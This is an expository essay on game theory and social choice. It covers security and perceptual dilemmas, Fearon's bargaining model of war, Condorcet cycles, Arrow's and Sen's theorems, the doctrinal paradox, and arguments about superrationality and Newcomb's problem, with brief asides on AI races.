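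The dilemma is worse when leaders don't understand it. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the alliance. Anyone who believes this will take the other side's alarm as proof of bad intentions. British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s when, determined not to provoke a needless conflict, they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

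### The perceptual dilemma

Researchers usually modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each superpower would most like to be the only one armed. The psychologist Scott Plous proposed a different model, the perceptual dilemma, in which both sides:

- prefer joint arms reductions to every other outcome;
- want above all to avoid disarming while the other arms;
- believe that the other would most like to arm alone.

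Both sides are in a stag hunt, since R is their best outcome and S their worst. But each thinks the other is playing a prisoner's dilemma and will arm, so it arms too. Cinque also confessed only because he expected Tanya to confess, but he was right about her. Here both sides are wrong, and neither finds out because the other's weapons seem to confirm what it believed.

Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, surveyed the United States Senate and stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed public statements from both countries. He found that both sides most wanted joint disarmament, but each wrongly thought the other would rather arm alone. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, added surveys in which members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated what American and Soviet leaders wanted. By then he accepted that the superpowers'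 preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, and he claimed only that this perceptual dilemma was now the better model.

The evidence about perceptions is more convincing than the evidence about preferences. Politicians have good reason to tell a researcher that they favour disarmament, whatever they would do if the other side disarmed. The Soviet respondents were also substitutes for the decision-makers, and the Australians and Israelis could report only how the superpowers looked from outside.

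### Races against imagined rivals

A state may even race against a rival who isn't racing. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at the University of Cambridge, gives two examples, one of which is the American atomic bomb project. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb and helped persuade the American government to look into one. In 1942, as the American project was growing into a vast industrial effort, the German authorities decided against a bomb project on that scale. The Allies did not establish this until late 1944, and the Americans continued with their project.

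Belfield's other story is about the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, and many of his colleagues believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might soon be able to destroy the American bomber force in a surprise attack. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, fewer than the United States.

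Szilard and Ellsberg were mistaken but not foolish. Each thought that falling behind would be catastrophic, and when the potential loss is large enough, even a small chance that the rival is racing justifies joining in. Of the two cases, the missile gap is closer to a paradoxical interaction, because both superpowers went on to build large arsenals that they might have done without. The United States and Germany were already at war, and it's hard to name an outcome that both governments would have preferred.

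### Bargaining and war

People who trust each other completely can still fail to cooperate if they prefer different ways of doing so. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, a forum post, describes two friends who want to meet at a pub but can't agree on which. If both go to the Xavier, Alice gets 20 and Bob 10. If both go to the Yggdrasil, Alice gets 10 and Bob 20. If each goes to their own favourite, they get 2 each, and if each goes to the other's, they get 1 each. Alice does better on average by going to the Xavier if she thinks there is more than about a 30% chance that Bob will go there, and Bob can reason in the same way about the Yggdrasil. If each thinks the other is equally likely to go to either pub, each goes to their own favourite and they don't meet.

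The post argues that the hard part of most collective action problems is agreeing on an arrangement, since people who deal with each other repeatedly could enforce many different ones by punishing defectors. A reader who checked five common examples of the prisoner's dilemma thought the claim held for four, including climate negotiations and the nuclear arms race. The exception was advertising, because the law limits what competing firms may discuss. This is one person's judgement of five cases, but bargaining does require that the parties can talk.

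Fearon starts from a harder case, in which the parties can talk and the alternative to agreement is war. War destroys lives and resources, so whatever division it leads to, both sides would have been better off agreeing to that division without fighting. Fearon asks why they fight anyway.

He imagines two states dividing $100. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth 50 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost states A and B fractions c_A and c_B of the stakes, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. The argument assumes that the states don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the stakes. Some stakes, like a throne, look indivisible, but states can usually compensate the loser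 with money or concessions elsewhere.

Fearon finds many common explanations of war incomplete because they don't show why the states fail to reach such a bargain. He counts the security dilemma as one of them, since it may explain an arms race but doesn't by itself explain the fighting. He considers two explanations adequate.

One is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Suppose that in the $100 example A doesn't know whether war would cost B $5 or $40, and thinks both equally likely. A can safely claim $54, since even a B with low costs prefers the remaining $46 to a war worth $45. If A claims $89, a B with high costs accepts but a B with low costs fights, so A averages (89 + 30)/2 = $59.50. A rational state therefore makes the larger claim and accepts a 50% risk of war. Asking B wouldn't help, because a B with high costs would also say its costs were low.

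In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings, since Russia would have had reason to make them even if it was bluffing. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its threats more believable by doing something a bluffing state would be less willing to do, such as mobilising troops, but that can bring war closer. Sometimes a state can't reveal how strong it is without helping its enemy. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not have explained why its chances were that good without giving away its plan of attack.

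Fearon's other explanation is that states can't commit themselves to keep a bargain. Suppose that two states have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year, and that the winner of a war takes all the money not yet divided. War costs each side $20. One state is declining, and its chance of winning is 80% this year but only 20% next year. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = $140 to the declining state and $20 to the rising one. If the declining state instead received $75 each year, it would have $150 and the rising state would have $50. Both would prefer this to war, but the rising state can't commit itself to the second payment. Next year, fighting would be worth nothing to the declining state (0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0), so the rising state could take everything. Even if the rising state gives up the whole $100 this year, that is less than $140, so the declining state attacks. This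 can happen even if it has no false beliefs or doubts about the other's character.

A large advantage from striking first can also make a bargain impossible to keep. If each state would win 75% of the time by attacking first, each needs at least 75 − 20 = $55 to stay at peace. Together they need $110, but there is only $100 to share. Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations to states that are close to building superhuman AI, and considers the inability to commit the greater danger.

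Fearon concedes that private information and the lack of an enforcer are always present in international politics, so they can't by themselves explain why one dispute ends in war and another doesn't. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining any particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon also accepts that leaders may be irrational, or may not bear the losses from the wars they start. In the second case, a war may be bad for both populations but not collectively irrational for the leaders who chose it.

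### A test for telling the cases apart

A simple way to distinguish these situations is to ask what each party would do if it were certain the other would cooperate. It would cooperate too in a stag hunt but defect in both chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, so telling those two games apart requires a second question.

| | Certain that the other will cooperate | Certain that the other will defect |
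|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Cooperate | Defect |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect |
| Chicken | Defect | Cooperate |

States in a perceptual dilemma would cooperate if each were certain that the other would, so inspections and other forms of reassurance could be enough. Reassurance wouldn't stop a bidder in the dollar auction, who would make one more bid if she knew that her rival was about to quit. It also wouldn't stop Fearon's rising state, which would use its new strength however accommodating the other state had been.

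The parties' behaviour is better evidence than their own answers, because a state that plans to exploit the other will also say that it wants to cooperate. In a later experiment, also published as *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) had people play either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma against different strategies. They remained competitive in both games when the strategy kept to the status quo, but when it offered disarmament initiatives, those in the perceptual dilemma cooperated significantly more than those in the prisoner's dilemma.

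## Collective irrationality in voting and group judgement

Diners, prisoners and drivers all choose separately. Social choice theory, as economists call it, is about people who decide together, usually by voting, and whether a group's decisions can be as consistent as those of its members.

### Condorcet's cycle

A town committee has money for one project: an arts centre, a bridge or a clinic. Its three members rank the projects like this.

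| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Arts centre | Bridge | Clinic |
| Emil | Bridge | Clinic | Arts centre |
| Farid | Clinic | Arts centre | Bridge |

Dora and Farid prefer the arts centre to the bridge, so the arts centre wins that vote by two to one. Dora and Emil prefer the bridge to the clinic, so the bridge wins the second vote. Yet the clinic beats the arts centre, because Emil and Farid prefer it. The majority's preferences form a cycle in which every project loses to one of the others, although each member's ranking is consistent.

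The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this paradox in 1785. The economist Duncan Black took up the subject in the 1940s. According to *Public Choice* (2024), he was surprised to find that only Condorcet and Charles Dodgson, the Oxford logician better known as Lewis Carroll, had worked out its elementary logic before him.

A cycle gives power to whoever decides the order of the votes. Suppose that the chair puts two projects to a vote and then puts the winner up against the remaining one:

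- If the arts centre faces the bridge first, it wins and then loses to the clinic.
- If the bridge faces the clinic first, it wins and then loses to the arts centre.
- If the clinic faces the arts centre first, it wins and then loses to the bridge.

The project that enters last always wins, so a chair who knows the members' rankings can get any of the three.

Members who look ahead can vote tactically. In the first of these orders, Dora can see that the arts centre would go on to lose to the clinic, her last choice. If she votes for the bridge instead, it wins the first vote and then beats the clinic. But when all three members look ahead, the three orders lead to the bridge, the clinic and the arts centre respectively, so the chair can still decide the outcome by choosing the order.

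With a fourth option, the chair can even get a project chosen that everyone ranks below another. Suppose the same money could also buy a smaller clinic, which each member ranks just below the full one. The bridge beats the full clinic, the arts centre beats the bridge, and the smaller clinic beats the arts centre because Emil and Farid prefer it. This result is collectively irrational, since all three members would rather have had the full clinic. But it depends on members voting for the option they prefer in each round without knowing what comes next. If Dora knew the smaller clinic came next, she would vote for the bridge over the arts centre, and the bridge would then beat the smaller clinic.

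How often cycles occur depends on what the group is deciding. If three voters each rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (about 5.6%) produce a cycle. Black showed that there is no cycle when the options lie along a line, like a small, a medium and a large budget, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. Cycles are unavoidable when three people split $90 by majority vote, because two of them can always gain at the expense of the third. For example, a division of 40, 50 and 0 loses to 60, 0 and 30, which loses to 0, 45 and 45, which loses to 40, 50 and 0.

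### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one rule, and another might avoid the cycle. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which rules could turn the rankings of individuals into a ranking for the group. He set out conditions that such a rule should meet and proved that no rule meets them all when there are more than two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states them as five:

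- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a result whatever rankings the members have.
- Social ordering: the result always ranks the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never in a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every member prefers one option to another, the group's ranking puts it higher too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
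- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Majority voting fails the second of these conditions, as the committee example shows, and a rule proposed by Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda fails the last. Under Borda's rule, a member choosing among three options gives two points to her first choice and one to her second. The committee's rankings give each project 3 points. Suppose Dora and Farid move the bridge to the top of their lists and Emil moves it to the bottom, while each member keeps the other two projects in the same order. The bridge now has 4 points, the clinic 3 and the arts centre 2. The clinic has moved ahead of the arts centre only because members changed where they ranked the bridge.

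To see why the conditions clash, suppose that Dora and Emil are the only members. They disagree about the arts centre and the bridge, and the rule has to do something about it. Say that it sides with Dora. By independence, it must then do so whatever the two of them think about the clinic. With the rankings in the table, the rest follows:

1. The arts centre ranks above the bridge, because the rule sides with Dora.
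2. The bridge ranks above the clinic, because both members prefer it.
3. The arts centre must therefore rank above the clinic, or the group's ranking would be inconsistent.

But only Dora prefers the arts centre to the clinic. By independence again, she gets her way whenever she prefers the arts centre and Emil prefers the clinic. Similar steps with other rankings extend this to every pair, which makes her a dictator. Calling the first disagreement a tie wouldn't prevent this, because the arts centre would still rank above the clinic if it tied with the bridge. If the rule sides with Emil, the same steps make him the dictator.

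Arrow's proof also assumes two people and three options, according to an outline in Dourado's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. In a larger group, similar reasoning shows that any coalition of two or more people that always gets its way contains a smaller one that does too. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single person who always gets their way.

### What the theorem proves

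Arrow proved that no rule of this kind yields a consistent ranking for every possible set of individual rankings. He did not prove that groups usually choose badly. For example, a committee whose members differ only about the size of a budget can vote by majority repeatedly without a cycle.

The theorem also assumes that a rule can use only people's rankings. If Farid's family badly needs a clinic and Dora would only mildly enjoy an arts centre, that difference seems relevant, but their rankings don't show it. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Amartya Sen, who won the Nobel prize in economics for work in this field, traces much of the field's pessimism to that restriction. Sen (1999) recounts in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that economists stopped comparing gains and losses between people in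 the 1930s, which left them with little more information than a ballot contains.

Sen also warns against reading too much into impossibility results. A theorist who wants to single out one rule adds conditions until only one rule meets them all. Adding one more condition can then rule out that rule too. An impossibility theorem may therefore mean only that the theorist imposed slightly too many conditions.

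In 1982 the political scientist William Riker drew a harsher conclusion, that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. His conclusion follows only if the people's will has to be a ranking that meets all five conditions. A majority that prefers a bridge to a clinic still exists even if a majority also prefers something else to the bridge.

A related theorem, more troubling for actual elections, shows that whenever there are at least three possible winners, every rule except dictatorship will sometimes give a voter reason to misstate her preferences, as Dora did when she voted for the bridge. Nida-Rümelin (1994), in *Praktische Rationalität*, considers this result especially awkward for theories of rational choice, which assume that individuals do whatever best serves their aims. Such individuals won't reliably give the honest rankings that a voting rule needs.

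### The doctrinal paradox

Groups have to agree on judgements as well as preferences. Suppose three judges are hearing a claim for damages. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he do what it forbade? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
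| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly from his own view of the case. But a majority finds that there was a contract, a majority finds that the defendant did what it forbade, and a majority finds that he isn't liable. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox.

Whether the defendant has to pay depends on the court's voting procedure. If the judges vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion from the results, he has to pay. If they vote directly on liability, he doesn't, but the court then has trouble explaining why, because Judge 2 and Judge 3 reject the claim for different reasons and a majority disagrees with each reason.

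The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised the case in 2002. They proved that no rule can do all of the following when a group judges two premises and their conjunction:

- accept any consistent set of judgements from each member;
- give every member the same weight;
- apply the same standard to every question;
- always produce answers that are complete and consistent.

The proof for three judges is short. If the judges have equal weight and every question has the same standard, the group's answer to each question can depend only on the number of votes. "There was a contract", "he did what it forbade" and "he isn't liable" each get two votes. A rule that sides with the majority accepts all three statements, which cannot all be true. A rule that sides with the minority rejects all three, which makes the defendant liable even though there was no contract and he did nothing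 it would have forbidden.

A group can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the four requirements. If it votes only on the premises, it gives up the common standard, because the conclusion no longer depends on how many members believe it. If it demands unanimity, it gives up completeness. In this case, the court would have no answer to any of the three questions, which a discussion group could accept but a court could not, because it has to decide.

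The judges disagree about the case, not about what they want, so the court's inconsistency need not leave all of them dissatisfied. At least one judge will think the verdict is correct, whichever way the court rules.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, found a case in which the group's views are inconsistent, as in the committee and the court, and everyone ends up worse off than they could have been, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

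There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and there are two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would sooner read it himself than let Lewd do so, which he thinks more dangerous. Lewd would enjoy the book, but Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains that his desire to corrupt Prude is even stronger. Their rankings are:

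- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.
- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.

A liberal would let each man decide for himself whether to read the book. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it". Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so a social ranking that respects both their rights and their agreement forms a cycle.

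Sen's theorem generalizes the point. If a rule respects unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each, then some set of preferences will produce a cycle. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's doesn't assume independence, so rejecting that condition doesn't avoid the result.

If both men simply use their rights, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it. This outcome is Pareto-inferior, since both would prefer that Prude read it and Lewd didn't. The resemblance to the prisoner's dilemma becomes exact with the addition of an outcome that Sen's example leaves out, in which both men read the book, one after the other. It is natural to suppose that this would be Prude's worst outcome and Lewd's best. With 4 for each man's first choice and 1 for his last, and with Prude's payoff first, the table is:

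| | Lewd leaves it | Lewd reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Prude leaves it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Leaving the book alone is Prude's dominant option, and reading it is Lewd's. Each gets 2, although 3 each was available.

This dilemma is unusual because each man cares what the other reads, and this externality makes them both worse off. If they cared only about their own reading, Prude would be content without the book and Lewd would be content with it.

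### Trading the rights

Prude and Lewd could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. Both would gain, and a right to decide something for oneself normally includes the right to bargain with it. According to this reply, liberty and unanimity don't conflict as long as people are free to make contracts.

Sen later answered that the parties may not want the deal, and that it may not be enforceable. Lewd can want Prude to read the book and still think that Prude's reading is none of his business, in which case he wouldn't propose the deal. Enforcing it would require someone to check that Prude was reading the book and that Lewd wasn't secretly reading it, which would threaten liberty more than the original problem did.

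The payoffs support the point about enforcement, because breaking the deal is each man's dominant option. The point about what the parties want is a weaker defence of the paradox. If respect for Prude's choices would stop Lewd from making the deal, Lewd may not prefer, all things considered, that Prude read the book.

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed taking individual rights out of the group's ranking. Each person settles his own affairs, and the group chooses only among the possibilities that remain. This avoids the cycle because the group never has to rank Prude's reading the book against Lewd's reading it. But Lewd still ends up with the book even though both men would prefer that Prude had it, so the prisoner's dilemma remains.

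*Liberal Rights in a Pareto-optimal Code* takes a different approach by applying the test of unanimity to the choice of a whole code of rights, as well as to the choices people make within it. Two people might both prefer a code that protects their right to choose what they read, even if it sometimes leaves them with a result neither likes best.

### Buchanan's objection

In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), the economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow had judged groups by a standard of rationality that makes sense only for individuals. A person whose preferences form a cycle is being irrational. But a committee has only its members and a voting rule, so when its votes form a cycle, nobody holds the inconsistent preferences and nobody is irrational.

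Econlib's *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter from a 1962 book by Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, goes further and argues that the outcomes of a vote are just the result of applying a rule to members' choices, with no reason to expect them to be orderly. Buchanan and Tullock also see no reason to think such order would be desirable. One might add that a cycle has an advantage for minorities, because another majority can always defeat the current one.

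Arrow replied in the second edition of his book that a consistent ranking matters because it stops the group's choice from depending on the path taken to it. The chair, for example, gets the clinic by holding the votes in the right order, and one can object to her power without believing that committees have minds. Later work found that a somewhat weaker form of consistency is enough to prevent this dependence on the path. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if Arrow's other conditions are kept, every rule with this weaker consistency gives each member of some group a veto.

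Other individualists have gone further than Buchanan's argument allows. DBx (2017), in *Quotation of the Day*, says Arrow and others proved that the will of the people doesn't exist, but Arrow proved only that no rule can always construct one that meets his conditions. Nozick also denied that a society chooses anything. According to The New York Review of Books, Sen spent much of his book *Rationality and Freedom* answering such critics.

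Buchanan's objection is serious against anyone who calls a voting cycle irrational. It has much less force against the claim that an outcome is Pareto-inferior, because that claim doesn't attribute preferences to a group. Chang (2000) writes in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that the Pareto principle applies when each individual prefers one state of affairs to another. Six diners who have each lost 6 on an expensive meal all wish that everyone had ordered the cheap one, so their outcome is Pareto-inferior whether or not the group has a preference of its own.

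Buchanan and Tullock come close to accepting this. They allow that one could define collective action as rational when it serves goals all the members share, but they think this definition is of little use in politics, where people want different things. Buchanan could still object to the word "irrational", because each diner chose sensibly and the diners made no choice as a group. But "collectively irrational" is shorthand for a comparison that each diner makes, and that comparison is true whatever word we use.

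### Incoherent rankings and missed agreement

The committee's cycle leaves the group with no coherent ranking of the three projects. But each project is some member's favourite, so switching from one to another would always leave at least one member worse off.

In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the two players agree that both staying silent is better for them than both confessing. Tanya and Cinque miss that outcome because each controls only one of the two choices. A binding vote would solve their problem, since both would vote for silence, but the committee's problem comes from how its members' votes combine.

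Someone can therefore call an AI race collectively irrational without showing that humanity, or the AI industry, has coherent preferences. The relevant comparison is each developer's or state's own, between the race it is in and a safer one that they could all have had.

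## Does rationality defeat itself?

Two prisoners who choose rationally get 1 each, while two who choose irrationally can get 3 each. It is tempting to blame rationality itself, and the argument for doing so has four steps:

1. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party has a dominant option.
2. Rationality requires each party to take it.
3. If all of them take it, they all end up worse off than if none had.
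4. Rationality therefore defeats its own aim, which is to get people what they want.

The third step is arithmetic, so the dispute is about the other three.

### Do the payoffs leave something out?

Suppose two strangers play for money, with T = $5, R = $3, P = $1 and S = $0. Defecting always earns a player more, but she may also care what the other gets. Say she values each dollar the other gets at w dollars. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to her and defecting is worth 5, so she should cooperate when w is above 2/3. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so she should cooperate when w is above 1/4.

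| What a dollar for the other is worth to each player | The game they are in |
|---|---|
| Less than 25 cents | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Between 25 and 67 cents | Chicken |
| More than 67 cents | Cooperation is dominant |

A sense of fairness changes the game differently, turning it into a stag hunt if both players have it. If exploiting a cooperator would make a player feel so bad that the $5 was worth only $2 to her, she would rather cooperate with someone who cooperates.

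Economists have often left such feelings out. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) traces the habit to Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that every agent acts only from self-interest. Edgeworth thought real people were mostly "impure" egoists, but he considered selfishness a good enough assumption for war and trade. Sen objects that people also act for their families, friends, communities and classes, even if few act for the good of everyone.

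Game theorists reply that a payoff includes everything the player cares about, including guilt and sympathy. If she still ranks the outcomes T > R > P > S, she is in a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, the game has been described incorrectly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* that the usual story obscures this because readers can't help sympathising with the other prisoner. In his example, four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that humanity has to share, in a single encounter, with an alien machine that has no feelings and aims only to make paperclips.

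| | The machine cooperates | The machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity cooperates | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humanity defects | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Hardly anyone would give up a billion lives for two paperclips, so defection is the dominant choice for humanity even by humane standards. But if both sides defect, a billion people die who would have lived if both had cooperated.

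Even players who care about each other can be in a prisoner's dilemma if defecting alone pays well enough. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay considered players who care twice as much about their own money as about the other's. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gains 10 and the other loses 5. Once a player's concern for the other is included, defecting alone is worth (2 × 10 − 5)/3 = 5 to her, and cooperating alone is worth (2 × −5 + 10)/3 = 0. Joint cooperation is still worth 3 and joint defection 1, so the players are still in a prisoner's dilemma.

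The first step is therefore sound for a true prisoner's dilemma, but we can't conclude that a situation is one from the money, prison terms or market share at stake.

### Commitment

The game theorists' reply has a drawback. Many economists infer preferences from choices, so someone who picks x over y has "revealed" that she prefers x. On this view, the second step is true by definition, because a player who cooperates has shown that she wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma, and nobody could ever turn down a dominant option.

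Sen calls this approach "definitional egoism", because it counts any consistent person, selfish or a "raving altruist", as maximising her own utility. He argues that we can infer less from choices than this approach assumes, since they may reflect a compromise between a person's welfare and other considerations. A single ranking can't describe her interests, values and behaviour at once. Sen says a person who has no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", as quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), a philosophy blog post.

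The most important of these distinctions is between sympathy and commitment. Someone who helps a stranger because the stranger's suffering upsets her acts from sympathy, and her welfare improves when the suffering stops. Someone who helps because she thinks it is right, even though she expects to be worse off, acts from commitment. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, adds that a person can follow rules that go beyond her own goals, even unselfish ones.

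Appealing to commitment is one way to accept the first step but reject the second. Two players may each prefer to defect and yet both cooperate because they follow a moral rule. Peacock notes in *Conclusion*, when discussing Sen's critique of self-interest, that they then do better by their true preferences than if they had acted on them. This is a good reason to want both players to have such a rule, but a player who follows it alone still gets S.

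### Hofstadter's letter

Douglas Hofstadter, a computer scientist, thought that reason alone should lead players to cooperate, without any moral rule. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose "C" (cooperate) or "D" (defect), without consulting anyone, as their move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If one defected and the other cooperated, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

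Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, explains why he hoped for twenty C's. Two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39, although neither influences the other. Similarly, he argues, if there is a rational answer to the letter, every rational player will reach it. They will therefore all choose C or all choose D, and since $57 is better than $19, a rational player chooses C. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason like this and count on each other to do so.

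Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and received $43 each, and the six who cooperated received $15 each. Sidney Nagel said he had lost sleep over the decision, but he defected because he thought his choice would not affect anybody else. Scott Buresh assumed, as Hofstadter wanted, that the others were like him. Since he felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, he predicted that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate, and calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting. Some of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to superrationality. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

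Hofstadter's argument is about people who all accept it, so the result doesn't refute it. But the result shows the danger of acting on the argument among people who don't accept it, even clever ones. Any of the six cooperators would have received $39 by defecting.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher David Lewis had already connected this disagreement with a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. You can take an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if he predicted that you would take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever the predictor has done. But the people who get the million are usually those who take only the opaque box.

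*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) describes two prisoners who can each take $1,000. Each also gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves his $1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 1,001,000, R = 1,000,000, P = 1,000 and S = 0. If the prisoners think alike, each one's choice is evidence of the other's, so each serves as the predictor in the other's Newcomb problem.

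Let c be the probability that both make the same choice. A prisoner who cooperates can expect cR + (1 − c)S, and one who defects can expect cP + (1 − c)T. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when

c > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

In Lewis's example, c only has to be above 0.5005, so the prisoners barely need to be alike. In Hofstadter's game, c has to be above 5/7, or about 71%. The required likeness rises with the difference between the payoff for exploiting the other player and the payoff for being exploited.

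Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should use such probabilities. Evidential decision theorists say she should choose the act that would be the best news about what she will get. Causal decision theorists say she should consider only what her act causes. Lewis, a causal theorist, would defect however alike the two prisoners were, because his choice would not affect the other's.

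Leslie (1991) objects by imagining a universe with two halves, where a person in one half has a perfect double in the other who copies everything he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he only has to throw a stone in his own. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it is as good as real causation for getting things done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both Leslie's position and the one he opposes still have committed supporters. It also reports that real twins cooperate more than strangers do in prisoner's dilemmas, though nothing suggests that they do so because of arguments like Leslie's.

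### Gauthier's readable players

The philosopher David Gauthier, best known for *Morals by Agreement* (1986), asked what kind of player it is rational to become. A straightforward maximiser always takes the option that is best for her. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. If others can tell which kind of player she is, her restraint gives her opportunities to cooperate that a straightforward maximiser doesn't have.

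Constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones only if people can judge each other's dispositions accurately enough. Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and half the population are constrained maximisers while the rest are straightforward maximisers. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other 80% of the time and otherwise both defect. If a straightforward maximiser can fool a constrained one 20% of the time, constrained maximisers average 1.7 and straightforward ones 1.4. If he can fool her 40% of the time, constrained maximisers average 1.6 and straightforward ones 1.8, so constraint is no longer the better strategy.

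Even players who can read each other's intentions perfectly may not cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one player who resolves to copy the other while the other resolves to do the opposite. They can't both succeed. If each resolves to copy the other, they may both cooperate or both defect, and nothing determines which. Peter Danielson avoided some of these difficulties by writing computer programs that could read each other's code. One of them, which approximated constrained maximisation, cooperated with copies of itself and defected against programs that always defected. Another program did as well in those matchups and also exploited programs that always cooperated, scoring 5 against them where Gauthier's kind of player scored 3.

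It is also unclear why a constrained maximiser would keep to her intention when it is time to act. If she can still change her mind, she does better by defecting, and the other player knows it. Players whose intentions are readable therefore gain from constraint only if they can make those intentions hard to revoke.

### Team reasoning

Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold developed the idea that people sometimes ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" A team reasoner works out which combination of choices is best for the group and then does her part, which means cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs.

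The clearest case for team reasoning comes from a simpler game. Two players each choose "high" or "low". They get 10 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they choose differently. Nearly everyone would choose high, but standard game theory only implies that a player should choose high if she expects the other player to. If she expects low, she should choose low, and the other player can reason the same way. If the players instead ask what they should do together, the answer is obviously high.

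A team reasoner also has to allow for the chance that the other player is thinking only of himself. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, her cooperation raises the pair's total even if he defects, because 5 + 0 is more than 1 + 1. If S, the lone cooperator's payoff, were −6 instead of 0, her cooperation would lower the total when he defected. Cooperating whenever one thinks as a team member would then raise the pair's average payoff only if each player had more than a 60% chance of thinking that way.

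The theory doesn't specify which group a person should think of as "we". Tanya might reason as one of a pair of robbers or as a citizen who wants robbers convicted.

### Binmore's reply

The economist and game theorist Ken Binmore argues that proposals of this kind either change the game or assume their conclusion. If two players are so alike that they can't choose differently, the outcomes in which only one defects are impossible. The players then face a single choice between payoffs of 3 each and 1 each, which is not a prisoner's dilemma. If they can choose differently, their rationality implies at most that they will make the same choice. That choice could just as well be defection, and the dominance argument gives a reason to expect it.

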